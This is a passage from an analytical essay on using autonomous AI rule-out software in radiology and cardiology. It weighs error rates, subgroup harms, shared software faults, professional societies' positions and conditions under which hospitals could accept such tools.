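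Patients may also care how an error happens. A patient whose tumour was missed because nobody opened the scan did not get an expert's attention, unlike one whose doctor studied the scan and missed the tumour. This is a reason to tell patients about the software, as the same statement recommends, and perhaps to offer a human reading to those who want one. It is a weaker reason to withhold the software from everyone else.

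### Error rates after the trial

A trial measures the error rate of one version of the software on one set of scanners and patients. The joint society statement *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology* says the performance of unchanged software can be expected to decline as equipment, scanning methods and patients change. Updates are also a risk, and the statement cites commercial breast screening software whose recall rate changed so much after an update that its users had to reset the cut-off.

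Human performance varies too, but a hospital can test software on thousands of stored exams before using it, which it could not do with a new technician. Variation is therefore a reason to test software locally rather than refuse it. Many hospitals do not test, however. The societies cite a survey in which a large majority of respondents did not regularly assess their AI's accuracy. ACR (2026) told the FDA that American practices get no dedicated payment for such checks, and that most would have to rely on the manufacturers' assurances.

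A filter placed before a radiologist who used to read everything cannot meet this premise, because it replaces no earlier stage and any finding it drops is a new loss.

### Safeguards in the rest of the path

Two stages with equal error rates can drop different findings, and experts may read differently after one than after the other. Radiologists also do things that nobody lists when a program replaces their reading. For example, a program may correctly find no cancer on a chest scan, but a radiologist might also have noticed emphysema or thinning bones.

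Hospitals usually check the software by comparing its results with radiologists' reports. They can't do this for exams that a rule-out stage clears, because no radiologist reads them. RSNA adds that when a hospital uses several programs at once, they may interact in ways that no single vendor can see.

One suggestion in ACR's letter to FDA would make such changes harder to detect. ACR wrote that FDA could consider relying on standalone accuracy, instead of studies of whether readers improve, if only doctors qualified to read the images unaided could use the software. But qualified doctors can still be misled, and a test of the software alone would not reveal this. In the experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, even very experienced radiologists graded fewer than half of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion they were shown was wrong.

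A hospital can avoid relying on the premise by testing the whole path, as the AITIC and MASAI trials did. If the new path loses no more than the old one, it doesn't matter whether each stage does equally well. But such trials are slow and expensive, and most software reaches hospitals without one.

### Graver misses

Equal numbers of errors can do unequal harm. *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology* recommends considering how often errors occur, how likely people are to notice and correct them, and how much harm follows if they don't. As a rough formula,

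expected harm = errors × (1 − share noticed × share of those corrected) × average harm per error

Suppose technicians make 20 errors per 1,000 cases. Colleagues notice half of them and correct 90% of those, so 11 errors reach patients. A program makes 15 errors per 1,000 cases, but colleagues notice only one in ten and again correct 90% of those, so about 14 reach patients. If each error does equal harm, the program is worse despite making fewer errors.

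Equal numbers of misses often do not cause equal harm. When Plesner and colleagues set a chest X-ray program to miss as many abnormal films as hospital reports had missed, it missed almost twice as many critical findings as the reports. A hospital can choose a more cautious cut-off, but the program will then clear fewer films. Research can show how many critical and minor findings each cut-off would miss, but not how many minor misses are as bad as one critical miss.

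### A worse-served group

Overall sensitivity can also rise while sensitivity falls for a minority of patients. Suppose radiologists catch 90% of cancers in every group of patients. A new path catches 92% in a group with nine-tenths of the cancers, but 75% in a group with the remaining tenth. Overall sensitivity rises to 90.3%, so the new path passes a test that only requires the average to be no worse, even though missed cancers in the smaller group have risen from 10% to 25%.

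A typical study would probably not detect a loss of accuracy in a smaller group of patients. With 200 cancers in total, the smaller group would have 20, and the new path would catch about 15 of them instead of 18, a difference that chance could easily produce. The disadvantaged group may also be one that nobody thought to examine. In Córdoba, nine of the 11 cancers that the program removed from review were in tomosynthesis exams, so much of the loss fell on women whose clinic used that type of X-ray.

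Present practice may also be unfair, and software could narrow a gap rather than widen it. The right test compares each group's results under the new path with its results under the old one. The case is harder when every group does better but one gains much less than the others. Refusing the software would then keep the groups closer together only by leaving everyone worse off, which seems hard to justify. If one group does worse, the gain to the others is a much weaker reason to accept the software.

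### The same fault everywhere

Radiologists make mistakes separately, but a faulty software update can cause the same mistake in every clinic that installs it. Suppose a country has 100 clinics, each with five cancers to find a month, and each clinic has a 1% chance every year of one bad month in which its staff miss one of the five. The country misses one cancer a year on average. Now suppose every clinic relies on the same program, which has a 1% chance every year of a faulty update that makes it miss one cancer in five for a month. The average is still one missed cancer a year, but 100 are missed in a single month, about once a century.

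The single large loss is worse in some respects. A second opinion offers no protection if the other hospital uses the same program, and re-reading a month of exams in every clinic at once could overwhelm the staff. Ordinary trials also miss the fault behind it, because they test a version of the program that works.

But a shared fault is easier to find and correct. A drop from five detected cancers to four in one clinic would go unnoticed, while a national drop from 500 to 400 would be far too large to blame on chance. Engineers could then correct the program once for everybody and rerun it on the stored exams, which isn't possible with a month of readings by a tired radiologist.

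These advantages depend on someone collecting the national figures and having the authority to withdraw an update. Installing the update in a few clinics first limits the damage but may not reveal the fault, because a drop from 25 cancers found to 20 across five clinics is within normal variation. Running the old and new versions on the same exams is a much more sensitive test, but it requires access to the old version. RSNA wants manufacturers to keep earlier versions available for a long time. The risk of simultaneous failure is a good reason to refuse a program that nobody can compare, withdraw or replace at short notice, but not to refuse shared software in general.

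### How staff spend the time saved

The promised benefit is usually that experts save time, but they do not always. ACR (2026) told the US health department that radiologists often spend extra time checking AI results, so in the short term the software tends to add to their work. That objection applies mainly to software that radiologists use while reading exams. Leaving exams unread does save reading time, but patients benefit only if the hospital uses that time for their care.

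The time saved could be worth more than the reading it replaced if it is used well. In Britain, GEMINI's additional panel found 11 more cancers by reviewing 1,345 exams that the software had flagged and radiologists had dismissed. With three readers for each exam, that would be 4,035 readings. In Córdoba, removing low-risk exams lost 11 cancers but saved 39,834 readings. The two programmes are too different for an exact comparison, but using about a tenth of the saved readings on a similar panel might have made up for the loss.

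If the hospital instead cuts radiologists' posts, the women affected by the added misses get nothing in return. If it uses the time to read emergency scans sooner, other patients benefit. A hospital might defend this as the best use of scarce staff, but it should say so openly, because women who attend screening reasonably expect the programme to be designed for their benefit.

### Where professional bodies and researchers stand

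In June 2020, after an FDA workshop, the chairs of ACR and RSNA asked the agency to hold off on autonomous AI in radiology. Ridley's *ACR, RSNA call on FDA to hold off on autonomous AI* reports that their request included programs that identify normal exams, so their objection covers rule-out. They wrote that the public must be assured that such software is as safe and effective as the physicians it replaces, including in using context and finding secondary conditions. They considered this level of safety "a long way off". *Radiologists to FDA* (Oakes, 2020) adds that they first wanted tests on varied data from many sites and wider experience with supervised software.

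This is a "no worse" standard, though a broad one, so the two organisations disagree with supporters of rule-out mainly about the evidence. The organisations also favoured some autonomous programs, such as those that look for undiagnosed chronic diseases in scans taken for other reasons. These can add findings without removing any scan from a radiologist's review.

In 2024, ACR and RSNA took a less absolute position jointly with the European, Canadian, and Australian and New Zealand radiology societies. *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology* asks for "a deeper evidence base and real-world track record" before AI gets greater autonomy, and for continuous monitoring to be in place before anyone uses autonomous programs. The societies suspected that, for some time, humans would need to supervise AI even when it declares a scan normal.

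In February 2026, ACR and RSNA replied to the petition to exempt some radiology software from FDA review. The petition concerned tools that assist radiologists, so the replies do not settle the question of unread exams. RSNA opposed the petition and warned that software failures may be silent. ACR set out conditions in case FDA granted it, including an independent national registry that would report performance by patient group. ACR described the software as augmenting expert judgement, not replacing it. Later that year, ACR (2026) approved its first practice parameter for imaging AI, with steps for using such software safely.

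Some researchers are more willing to leave exams unread. Yao and Chae describe a retrospective study by Moshina and colleagues of 30,724 Norwegian tomosynthesis exams. That study is the source of the proposal to send only high-risk exams to a radiologist, which would cut reading by about 70% and miss 2.7% of the cancers that screening had detected. The AITIC researchers see promise in this approach but want further safeguards first. The loss in Córdoba's tomosynthesis exams was roughly estimated at nearer 10%, which supports their caution.

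In Britain, the Royal College of Radiologists' *Regulating the use of AI in healthcare* (2026) bases its evidence requirements on a tool's complexity and impact, and covers upgrades and national monitoring. In a joint statement with two other professional bodies, reported in SoR's *The AI healthcare ‘revolution’ must be led by expert clinicians* (2026), the college called for expert clinicians to lead the use of AI, with a trained and funded workforce. The Australian and New Zealand college's *Autonomous AI Position Paper* (RANZCR, 2024) is more explicit, and advocates keeping a human in the loop.

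Regulators have nevertheless allowed some autonomous reading in Europe. Oxipit (2025), a company with an obvious interest, says that its program has European certification to report normal chest X-rays autonomously. It also says that British radiation rules allow this only under certain conditions, and that concerns seem to fade if a radiologist can sign the report and the hospital has strong quality checks. But a signature adds little protection unless the radiologist looks at the film, which would take up most of the time saved. AuntMinnieEurope's *Does AI toll the beginning of the end for chest x-ray reporting?* (2026) reports the view that a human remains ultimately responsible for what AI misses. This view has the same problem, because a radiologist can take responsibility for the decision to leave such films unread, but not for the content of a film that nobody opened.

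### Replacing technicians

The argument works well for software that replaces technicians who select excerpts of heart recordings. Physicians already work from excerpts, so the software does not take away an expert's reading of the full recording. The software also missed far fewer diagnoses than the technicians did, so adopting it addresses their high miss rate, which needed fixing.

The weakest premise is that the rest of the path works as before. Physicians would receive about 100 more false alarms per 1,000 patients, and some might start to dismiss real alarms. The study did not test this. The clinic would also replace many technicians, who each have different weaknesses, with one program.

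Neither problem justifies keeping the old arrangement if the study's results hold up. A clinic could introduce the program while a few technicians continue to analyse complete recordings from a random sample of patients. The technicians would find what the program leaves out and keep the skills needed to take over if it failed. The clinic should also count how often physicians reject true alarms and compare results between groups of patients.

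### A filter before a single reader

The argument fails when a clinic adds a rule-out filter before a radiologist who now reads every mammogram. The filter doesn't replace an existing stage, so it can only reduce the number of cancers detected unless the radiologist reads differently, and no second reader checks the mammograms it removes. Suppose a clinic reads 10,000 mammograms a year and detects about 63 cancers. If the filter matched the results of the Norwegian proposal, the clinic would avoid 7,000 readings and miss one or two of those cancers. That might be worthwhile, but the clinic couldn't defend the change as "no worse" because it would find fewer cancers.

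The clinic could try to make up the loss by also using the software to assist the radiologist, as in Córdoba, but it could do that without leaving any exam unread. To justify the filter, the clinic has to show that the saved time does more good than reading the skipped exams would have done.

Supporters of autonomous reading have compared it with IDx-DR, a program that the FDA authorised to detect diabetic eye disease. ACR and RSNA (2020) reject the comparison because IDx-DR helps doctors who are not eye specialists decide which patients to refer to one. A false negative from IDx-DR or a mammogram filter can leave disease untreated, but the filter removes a reading that would otherwise have happened, while IDx-DR may test patients whose eyes no specialist would have examined.

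By the same reasoning, the filter is much easier to defend where experts would otherwise read the exams too late or not at all. A region with one radiologist and a six-month queue might do better with it. A clinic there would still need to show that it had no other way to get the exams read.

### Conditions for acceptance

The five premises support adoption because, if they hold, the new path is at least as good in every important respect and better in one. To rely on that reasoning, a hospital needs to meet the conditions below. Studies can settle the empirical part of each condition, but the rest depends on how much harm people are willing to accept.

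| Condition | Empirical | Judgement |
|---|---|---|
| The comparison is with the best path the hospital could run | How well that path performs and what it costs | What the hospital can reasonably afford |
| The whole path catches as many findings | The difference in a paired study or trial | How large a possible loss to tolerate |
| Serious misses do not increase | How many misses of each grade occur | Which misses count as serious |
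| No group does worse | Each group's results on both paths | Which groups to compare, and how much uncertainty to accept for small ones |
| Staff can detect and reverse a fault | How quickly tests reveal a faulty version and staff restore the old one | How large a rare, simultaneous loss to risk |
| Patients receive the benefit | Waiting times and how staff use the hours saved | Whether some patients' gains can justify others' losses |

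No trial can prove that a component causes exactly zero loss of accuracy, so even after a strong result, someone must decide how much possible harm is acceptable. Manufacturers and hospital managers should not make that decision alone, because they benefit from the savings while patients are harmed by missed findings.

A component that fails one of these conditions may still be worth using. The hospital then has to argue, as the hospital with the growing queue could, that the benefit outweighs a real loss. It has to estimate both and say openly that some patients will have findings missed that a radiologist would have caught.
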